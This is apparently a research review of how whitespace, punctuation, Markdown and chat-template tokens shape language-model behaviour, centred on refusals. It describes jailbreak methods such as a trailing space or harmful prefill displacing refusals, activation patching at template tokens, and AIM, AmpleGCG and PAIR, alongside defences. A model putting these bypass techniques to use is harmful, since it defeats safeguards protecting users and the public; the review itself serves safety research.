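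| Model | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stop words | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Punctuation mattered little for short questions and more for long texts. This fits the idea that models use punctuation to store context, but there are simpler explanations. Without full stops, it is harder to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, and a long text without punctuation is unlike almost anything in the training data.

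To limit the loss of meaning, Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o delete only the stop words and punctuation that the text could do without. Scores still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 2.8 to 6.1 points on BABILong. But on BABILong, the scores of Mistral and Qwen fell slightly more than when every stop word and punctuation mark was deleted. The number of deleted tokens cannot explain that, so noise or side effects of the editing probably account for some of the losses.

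Changing the activations instead of the text avoids these problems. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They first fine-tuned each model on short logic puzzles, which give facts and rules and then ask a question whose answer is true, false or unknown. To test whether punctuation was necessary at a given layer, they set the activations of the full stops and question mark to zero there and checked whether accuracy collapsed. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept only the punctuation activations, set the rest to zero, and checked whether accuracy stayed high.

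Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Much of the GPT-2 result depends on the question mark, which was sufficient by itself in the last five layers. In the example puzzles, the question mark is also the last token, and a language model computes its answer from the last position. The information has to be at that position by the late layers, whatever the token is, so the result may be due more to position than to punctuation.

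The full stops provide better evidence because they come earlier in the text. Chauhan and colleagues copied the activations of the first full stop from one puzzle into another and then asked about the first puzzle. At layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the copied activations about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but was very small in Gemma. Some models therefore seem to gather information about a sentence at its full stop, but not all do.

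### Features for sentence boundaries and Markdown

A complete inventory of a model's features would come closest to showing what share of the model is devoted to formatting. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped all 36,864 features in a dictionary for one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a program placed features with similar descriptions close together. The map has groups for sentence endings, dashes, list markers and decorative symbols. Marcílio-Jr and Eler do not report how many features these groups contain, and one layer of a small model would be a poor basis for a general estimate.

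Counting such descriptions could also miss many formatting features. Sinii and Balagansky found that automatic descriptions often failed to mention that a feature tracks position in the line. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem when they read examples by hand. They recognised what the counting features did only after testing them on specially wrapped text.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a feature that responds to the asterisks Markdown uses for bold type, but the feature's automatic description refers to sections that highlight key attributes.

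Sun and colleagues studied reward models, which score responses during training so that the assistant learns to produce responses that score well. Many of these models score a wrong answer in neat Markdown higher than a correct one in plain text. The researchers generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3. But the search covered only the first ten layers, because the feature dictionaries worked badly on later ones, so it cannot rule out formatting features deeper in the model.

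Switching off ten features reduced reward models' preference for Markdown. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the benchmark's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the correct response does. It changed by only about 1 point when both responses had the same format. The dictionaries have about 131,000 features per layer, so a tiny fraction of the features can have a considerable effect.

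A cruder method reduced accuracy much more. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the activations for Markdown and for plain text, and overall accuracy fell from between 66 and 71 percent to between 47 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two models switched from favouring Markdown to favouring plain text. But accuracy also fell sharply when the formats were the same, which suggests that the subtraction removed information about content too. Formatting does not seem to occupy a separate part of the activations that researchers could measure and remove.

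### Markdown in the training data

Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that training data contain a great deal of Markdown, because GitHub, Stack Exchange and many documentation sites use it, though there is no public figure for its share. If so, models would be expected to learn it. According to Freeburg, they learn a general habit of marking structure, which persists as em dashes when a user asks for plain prose. Em dashes are acceptable in prose but resemble the dashes that separate items and sections in Markdown. Later training on human ratings strengthens or weakens the habit.

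Freeburg asked twelve models for essays, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed almost all headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 10.6 without the instruction, while two Llama models produced none in either case. A sample of published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1.

These results show that later training strongly influences em dash use, but they provide little evidence about whether the habit originated in Markdown. The evidence about pretraining comes from one Llama model before it was trained as an assistant. It produced Markdown without being asked, but only 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, well below the human average. Models could also have learned to use em dashes from books and journalism. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on data with different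 amounts of Markdown and compare their prose.

### From layout to safety behaviour

These findings suggest a simple argument that a model's safety behaviour will depend on layout. Models represent layout in their activations because it helps them predict text, and those representations can influence what the models do.

Good evidence shows that models represent line position, indentation, tables and Markdown. Not all models do this equally well. GPT-2, for example, only weakly represents the number of characters in a line. How useful a pattern is for prediction depends on how often it appears in the training data.

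Changing these representations can also change a model's behaviour. Altering six dimensions changed where Haiku broke a line, and switching off ten features changed which responses reward models preferred. But a representation may influence only a narrow range of outputs. Removing Haiku's character count had little effect on any predictions except those of line breaks. Knowing that a model represents some aspect of layout therefore does not show which behaviours that aspect will affect.

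We cannot infer from what is known about line counts and Markdown features whether a model's safety behaviour depends on formatting. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their layout, or the training examples may have been so uniform that refusal came to depend on their format.

In Sun and colleagues' results, the Skywork reward model's strong preference for Markdown often misled it about other subjects but rarely about safety. Before any change to its features, the model got only 47.3 percent of the hard comparisons right across all subjects. In the safety category, it averaged 96.5 percent over easy, normal and hard comparisons. Because the three levels are weighted equally, it must have got at least 89.5 percent of the hard safety comparisons right. However, scoring a finished response is a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request,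 so this result does not show that refusals are equally stable.

Even if a model devotes little of its capacity to formatting, one unusual token can affect a response if it changes the information that a refusal depends on. A link between formatting and refusal is plausible because researchers have found refusal signals at the tokens of the chat template, and the opening tokens of a response can steer the rest of it.

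Showing that a model's internal representation of layout affects its refusals takes two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers give the model the same harmful and harmless requests in different layouts and compare how often it refuses. In the second, they change the activations that represent the layout, without changing the text, and check whether refusals change in the same way. If refusals vary with the text but not with those activations, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in an unfamiliar token or in how the researchers count refusals.

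## How one added space can displace a refusal

Lin and colleagues discovered by accident that a single space can make a chat model stop refusing. An error in another experiment had added a space to the end of Vicuna-7B's chat template, and the model often answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The researchers then added the space on purpose to the templates of fourteen open models.

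### One space after the template

The test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests for things like misinformation and help with crimes. The researchers put each request into the model's usual template and added one space at the end, after the label that opens the assistant's turn. The response therefore began with the space, which acted as a one-token prefill. The table gives the attack success rate for each model.

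| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

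Size did not reliably protect models from the effect of the added space. Qwen2-72B, the largest, refused every request without the space but failed to refuse 37 of them with it. The smaller differences for MPT and Falcon mean little, because MPT's rise of 6 points could be chance with only 100 requests, and Falcon answered most requests even without the space.

These rates count every response without a refusal phrase as harmful. Lin and colleagues checked 80 responses by hand and found six miscounted, including harmless answers, gibberish, computer code and refusals in other languages. One of Vicuna's refusals was in Chinese, so the English list of refusal phrases missed it. Some responses the researchers accepted as harmful were also of little use. Vicuna, for instance, wrote that the moon had landed on the White House when asked for a message that spreads fake news.

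Vicuna's 100 percent therefore means only that it never used one of the listed phrases, and some of its answers may not have been usable help. Still, the errors are too few to explain so large a rise. The space also didn't simply break the models, since Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell only from 38.7 to 36.3 percent.

### Where the space has to be

In the 2024 version of the paper, Lin and colleagues also tried the space in other parts of Vicuna-7B's template. The attack success rate stayed at 3 percent when they put the space at the start of the template, just before the user's message, or just after it. Doubling the spaces between the parts of the template also left the rate at 3 percent, and replacing them with line breaks lowered it to 1 percent.

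Adding a space at the end of a user's message would therefore probably not change Vicuna's refusals, because the assistant's label still comes between that space and the response. Only people who control the template or can prefill the response can cause the effect. They could do so by accident, since it is easy to leave an extra space at the end of a long template without noticing.

Other whitespace at the end of the template had much weaker effects on Vicuna. The rate was 26 percent with a line break, 21 percent with two spaces and 6 percent with a tab. Many tokenisers store two spaces as a different token from one, so adding a second space doesn't simply strengthen the effect. Several punctuation marks produced rates between 85 and 91 percent. In a manual review, characters other than the space were more likely to produce gibberish, so those figures probably overstate how much harmful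 help the model gave.

Lin and colleagues also tested two commercial models through interfaces that let them prefill the response. Adding a space did not weaken either model. The rate stayed at 0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 19 to 15 percent for GPT-3.5. Adding the digit "1" raised the rate to 28 percent for Claude and 58 percent for GPT-3.5. Adding the word "Sure" raised it to 68 percent for Claude but lowered it to 14 percent for GPT-3.5.

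### From a space to a list

According to Lin and colleagues, the space works by leading the model to start a list. A lone space is rare in pretraining text and usually comes before a number, so when a response begins with one, the model tends to continue with a number. A number in that position usually opens a numbered list. Helpful answers are often lists, so the model fills in the items instead of refusing. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

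The counts of web text described earlier support the claim about pretraining. But the added space had no effect on Llama-2, which uses the same tokeniser as Vicuna and Guanaco, so what usually follows a lone space in pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers also recorded the first token that nine of the smaller models wrote. Without the added space, none began with a number. With it, Guanaco did so for 98 percent of requests, Mistral for 97 percent and Vicuna for 82 percent. The other six never did, although two of them stopped refusing most requests. ChatGLM usually began with letters, and the original Llama began with more whitespace. Llama may have written a number one token later, but the published results cover only the first token. These results directly support the list explanation in three models.

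The link between starting a list and giving a harmful answer is mostly inferred. Lin and colleagues searched 365,184 responses from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and found numbered lists in about 27 percent. Lists are therefore common, but the explanation also requires them to be rarer in refusals than in helpful answers. This data can't show that, because it came from a copy of ShareGPT without the refusals. The tests on Claude and GPT-3.5 are better evidence, because they supplied the digit "1" as the start of a list and refusals became less frequent.

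Llama-2's resistance may come from its fine-tuning. It already begins every response with a space, so when one is added, it continues with a word as it normally would. However, the original Llama also begins every response with whitespace, and it was one of the most affected models, so what a model has learned to write after the space must also matter. This fits the finding that Vicuna resisted the added space much better after fine-tuning on responses that began with one.

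### Explanations that do not need a list

The partial token problem that Xu and colleagues describe is a simpler possible explanation, and it would also apply to models that did not start a list. A refusal that begins with "I" normally starts with a token that includes the space before the word. Once the space is there, that token would add a second one. If safety training raised the probability of that token, the extra space could make the refusal less likely, whatever the model writes instead. Lin and colleagues did not test this separately from the list explanation.

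The unfamiliar ending of the prompt could also disrupt a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing the last tokens of the chat template greatly reduced refusals in two models, and attributes this to the input being unlike anything in their training. But unfamiliar input doesn't always have this effect. Lin and colleagues compared each model's most likely next tokens with and without the added space. These were nearly the same for Llama-2 and Llama-3 and very different for Vicuna and MPT, yet MPT's attack success rate rose by only 6 points. A large change in the predictions can replace one kind of answer with another instead of replacing a refusal with an answer.

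The 2024 version of the paper adds a mathematical argument for why the last token matters so much. A model predicts the next token from its activations at the last position, which collects information from earlier positions through attention. If s is the vector for an added last token, the attention that it gives to position j is

Aⱼ = exp(sᵀHxⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵀHxᵣ)

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, H is a matrix of learned parameters, and the sum runs over all positions, including the new one.

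Suppose a refusal depends on fewer of these vectors than there are dimensions. Then some s makes sᵀHx zero for all of them, so each of their numerators is exp(0) = 1. Scaling up s increases sᵀHs, which is part of the denominator, so the attention to those vectors shrinks towards zero. One added token can therefore remove almost all of the last position's attention to the vectors the refusal depends on.

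The proof assumes that H is positive definite, so sᵀHs > 0 for every nonzero s. It also allows s to be any vector, whereas a real model has a fixed vocabulary. The proof shows that such a token could exist in principle, but it doesn't show that the space is such a token.

### Why the start of a response matters

None of this explains why a model that has started a harmful answer does not stop and refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason. Safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response and has much less effect on later ones. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

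To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models from which they came. At each position in an answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions,

D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

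Training can easily produce this pattern. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. People who write example responses rarely begin to help and then refuse. In training that scores the model's own responses, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

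Qi and colleagues also found that starting a response with a refusal greatly reduced harmful responses from base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers prefilled the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such an apology.

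The opposite kind of prefill made a safety-trained model more likely to give harmful responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave them by default, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time with the first forty. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which a response starts harmfully and switches to a refusal. This reduced the rates to 2.8 and 4.5 percent, so safety training does not have to be shallow.

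Harmful fine-tuning provides further evidence that refusals depend on the opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. It rose to only 4.6 percent when they used the same examples but strongly limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response.

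*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds a related pattern in slightly newer models. It identifies the tokens most closely tied to each model's safety behaviour. The top ten for Llama-3.1-8B include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill" and "assist", mostly pieces of a stock refusal. The list for Gemma-2-9B is similar.

Shallow safety training helps explain Lin and colleagues' result, because the added space comes exactly where the training had most of its effect. But shallow training doesn't guarantee that a space will displace a refusal. Five tokens of a harmful answer overcame Llama-2-7B's refusals in Qi and colleagues' test, while an added space never did in Lin and colleagues'. The harmful tokens replaced the refusal's opening and began to answer the request, whereas after a space the model could still open with a refusal.

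### Opening tokens and training data

Lin and colleagues could only infer that training data gave the lone space its effect. Testing this directly would require changing the data and retraining the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, ran this kind of test on words that begin solutions to math problems. They mainly used the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data.

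Without any prefill, the model solved 42 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500. Wang and colleagues then prefilled two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks as the first and "Okay" as the second. Accuracy rose to 78 percent, slightly above the 75 percent of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The two tokens contain no advice about mathematics, but "Okay" opened 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions written by other models) in a late stage of the model's training.

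To test whether this association was the cause, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of the training data and repeated that stage of training. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. The original "Okay" still worked about as well, probably because the model had learned the association in earlier training. When the researchers also edited the data to put "Okay," at the start of short questions and answers, "Okay" lost its effect.

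These experiments are strong evidence that training data can give a word an effect unrelated to its meaning. The effect also depends on the word's position. Accuracy was 38 percent without "Okay", about 70 percent when "Okay" opened the first or second paragraph of a response, and between 23 and 30 percent when it opened a later one.

Wang and colleagues then tested refusals with XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They collected eight responses to each request, and a safety judge labelled refusals and harmful content separately.

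| Start of the response | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Two line breaks, then "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

The two openings with "Okay," differ only in the punctuation and whitespace before the word. Replacing the space with a full stop and two line breaks more than doubled the share of unsafe requests that the model refused and almost eliminated harmful responses. The change also reduced over-refusal, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to answer. The line breaks alone do not make a response safe, since the model gave many harmful responses when "Sure," followed them.

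With line breaks before "Okay", the model usually began to reason about the request, noting for example that it was illegal, before it answered or refused. With a space, it tended to answer at once. Its responses averaged about 600 tokens with line breaks and 140 with a space. At the end of the opening with line breaks, the activations from training documents that most closely matched the model's activations all came from reasoning traces. For the opening with a space, only a quarter did, and the share soon fell to 4 percent.

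This is the most direct recent evidence that a change of whitespace can alter refusals, but it comes from a base model without a chat template. In two Qwen3 base models, the opening with line breaks and "Okay" made refusals of unsafe requests less frequent, so it is not a safe opening for every model. Wang and colleagues showed that training data can create such cues for mathematics, but they did not test how their edits to the training data affected refusals. The cues for refusal plausibly arose in the same way, but this is still an inference.

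### The empty thinking block in DeepSeek-R1

A pattern in the opening tokens can also accompany refusals without causing them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, writes out its thinking between two markers before it answers. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that when a 70-billion-parameter version refused a question, it usually wrote no thinking between the markers.

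They examined 300 of its responses, balanced between refusals and other answers. The block was empty in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses with an empty block were refusals. The other 40 percent included brief replies to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the official positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

To test whether an empty block causes refusals, Rager and colleagues forced the block to be empty for 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered. The model refused three of them, including one about types of tea. An empty block is thus a good sign that DeepSeek-R1 may be refusing, but it rarely makes the model refuse a harmless question. Most likely, certain topics trigger a memorised response that includes the empty block.

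Rager and colleagues do report a smaller effect on the model's predictions. They took the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Okay" immediately after the thinking block, and divided the difference with an empty block by the difference with normal thinking. The ratio was 3.43, which they interpret as a greater tendency to refuse when the block is empty. This interpretation is correct only if "Sorry" had the higher score in both cases. If "Okay" had the higher score in both, the differences are negative, and a ratio above 1 means that the empty block made "Sorry" less likely relative to "Okay".

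The experiment also leaves open whether an empty block changes the model's response to sensitive questions, where it may be closer to refusing. Text inside the block can change the response to such questions. In one example, the model refused to discuss what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but it described the protests when the researchers started its thinking with "I know that".

### The gap in tests of newer chat models

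No published study appears to test whether whitespace alone changes refusals in chat models from 2025 or 2026. Outside researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment on some commercial models, such as recent Claude models, because they reject prefills, but researchers can still prefill responses in open-weight models.

In the closest recent test of whitespace, *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added different combinations of spaces, tabs and line breaks to the ends of 164 programming problems. A model with 7 billion parameters and an ordinary tokeniser solved between 0 and 34 percent of them, depending on the ending. Its score fell almost to zero when the ending was a space followed by a line break, or two line breaks. Trailing whitespace can therefore still disrupt a recent model, but these results don't show whether it would stop a chat model from refusing.

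Studies of refusal in newer models have changed much more than the prompt's whitespace. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, note that little research exists on how prompt variations affect attack success rates. They tested seven open models, adding or removing a safety instruction, a request to begin the answer in a certain way, and several kinds of attack. These changes often had statistically significant effects.

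Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had each refused and rewrote each one in 25 ways. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent of the new versions and GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent, but 31.8 percent of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7 percent of those to GPT-4o had at least one version that the model did not fully refuse. Some rewrites asked for less detail or a more general description, which changes what counts as an acceptable response, and chance variation between runs could explain some of the other failures. A whitespace test would therefore need many requests and repeated runs, because a model with a high average refusal rate can still be inconsistent in refusing a substantial number of requests.

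## Chat template tokens, speaker roles and refusal

A chat template puts the same few tokens between each user message and the response. In Llama 3's template, these tokens include the word "assistant" and end with two line breaks. Lin and colleagues tried adding a space at different places in Vicuna's template, and it displaced refusals only at the end of the tokens between the message and the response. These tokens may therefore do more than separate two pieces of text.

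Developers rely on a chat template's role labels to get a model to follow the user's instructions but not instructions on a web page it reads. Studies of models' activations suggest that the tokens before the response strongly affect refusals, but that the tags around a passage often don't determine which speaker the model attributes the passage to.

### The tokens just before the response

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety-trained models depend too heavily on the template tokens between the message and the response. A language model reads from left to right, so only template tokens that come after the message can collect information from the whole message through attention. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations between requests must come from the text before them.

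The researchers studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For every attention head, they measured how much of the last token's attention went to the template tokens and how much to the message. The shift for each region is

δ = α(harmful) − α(harmless)

where α is the region's average share of that attention. For the template tokens, large increases were more common than large decreases. The opposite was true for the message. One head in Llama-3-8B, for example, attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

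Attention shows where a head gets its information, but not whether that information affects the response. Leong and colleagues therefore copied activations from the harmless request into the harmful one, either at the message tokens or at the template tokens. They measured the effect with the score

m = h · d

where h is the last token's activations in the final layer, and d is the average of those activations for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. A higher score means that the model is closer to the state in which it answers. Copying the activations at the template tokens raised the score substantially, even when the researchers did so in only a few important heads. Copying them at the message tokens had little effect.

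The message still affects the model's response. By the last token, the template tokens already contain information from the message, and the model seems to use this summary instead of the message's own tokens.

Leong and colleagues also tested complete responses to harmful requests, replacing some of the template tokens' activations with those from harmless requests. This attack succeeded at least as often as three published jailbreak methods (ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). Two Llama 3 models that had resisted those methods fairly well were much less resistant to this one. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so a user cannot do this through a chat window.

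Jailbreaks that change only the user's message also affect the model's activations at the template tokens. In Llama-3-8B, a probe detected much weaker signs of harmfulness at these tokens when a jailbreak succeeded. When a jailbreak failed, the signal started weak but rose sharply in the middle layers.

To make refusals less dependent on the template, the researchers applied the same kind of probe to the response. If the activations at a response token pass a threshold for harmfulness, their method adds the probe's harmfulness direction to those activations, which triggers a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for the three jailbreak methods. AIM is a fixed handwritten prompt, AmpleGCG adds a machine-generated string of characters, and PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

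| Model | Jailbreak | Ordinary response | Response with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The improvement is large, though PAIR still succeeded fairly often. These rates cannot show whether the probe would also interrupt harmless responses.

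### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Leong and colleagues' score compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Since safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the score could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by studying harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse.

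*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* began with the observation that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed all the template tokens after the user's message, according to a post about the work. The unfamiliar input may explain part of this drop, as it may in other experiments that delete template tokens. The drop led the researchers to compare activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the template.

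In one study, researchers sorted requests into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's message, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model was about to answer resembled other harmful requests. By the end of the chat template, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request resembled the harmless ones that it answered.

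Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for each property by subtracting average activations. Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. But the two directions are quite different. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

To find out what each direction does, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm.

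The evidence about the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction produced an answer that is the opposite of a refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also gives "No", although the correct answer is "Certainly". The direction may only make "No" more likely, which would hide any change in the assessment. When a reader raised a related objection, the researchers agreed that the direction may produce refusal words more directly than a decision to decline.

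The harmfulness signal can help detect harmful prompts even when a model does not refuse them. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the signal identified 75 percent of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety judge. The signal changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that how separate the two signals are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two signals' directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

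Chua and colleagues also looked at these signals during successful jailbreaks. Asking the model to play a character left the harmfulness signal in place but weakened the refusal signal. Hiding the request in computer code weakened both. Rewriting the request with PAIR weakened the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still gave a harmful response. A refusal signal at the template tokens therefore does not always make the model refuse.

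In the character and PAIR jailbreaks, the harmfulness and refusal signals became strong again while the model was writing its harmful response, but in the code jailbreak they were only moderate. Chua and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that makes the two signals appear together before and during the response. The method reduced the average attack success rate to about a fifth of its original level in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

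### Refusal signals in reasoning models

The templates of reasoning models include another fixed group of tokens, which closes the thinking and opens the answer.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it to every token before the answer. In several models with weak safety behaviour, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the thinking, levelled off, then fell sharply at the tokens that close the thinking. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

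The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly measure harmfulness rather than refusal. A second experiment gives better evidence about refusal. Yin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that lowered the probe's score at the closing tokens, and when they switched these heads off, the attack success rate in poorly aligned models fell below 10 percent.

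A similar drop can occur before the thinking starts. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had partly similar refusal signals until the end of the prompt. In the reasoning models, the signal then dropped at the first token of the response, usually a word such as "Okay".

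The researchers next trained a single artificial token to make the models safer, without changing their other parameters. They also trained a separate version to go before the user's message. The table gives the attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | No added token | Token before the message | Token just before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
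| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |

Both versions used the same training data and settings, so the position of the token probably explains the difference. The token also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 5.2 to 11.6 percent for the Llama model and from 13.2 to 37.2 percent for the Qwen model. Some of the safety improvement, especially for Qwen, may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse more.

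*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the content of a reasoning model's thinking also affects whether it refuses. For some requests, different thinking after the same prompt led to different outcomes, while repeated answers from the same thinking hardly varied. The template tokens at the end of the prompt were identical in all these runs, so they cannot determine every refusal in a reasoning model.

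### Repeating the assistant's label during a response

In their work on shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues showed that a model often continues a harmful response once it has begun one. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether repeating the template's assistant label partway through such a response would make the model refuse.

The researchers first measured the problem with much longer prefills than earlier studies had used. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful responses, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these responses as prefills for other models. A 25-token prefill reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, even in recent models such as gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which still accepted prefills, refused fewer than 25 percent of the requests after a 100-token prefill.

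Any-Depth Alignment checks a response at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. At each check, it copies the conversation, adds the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, it stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the response continues. The method requires no extra training. Adding the opening tokens again raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95 percent, even after 500 tokens of a harmful response.

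A second version applies a probe to the activations at the added label, so the model does not have to write anything. The table compares both versions with other methods on Gemma-2-9B after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. The first four columns of figures show refusal rates on different sets of harmful requests, and the last shows the refusal rate on safe requests from XSTest.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | Safe requests |
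|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Repeating the label | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
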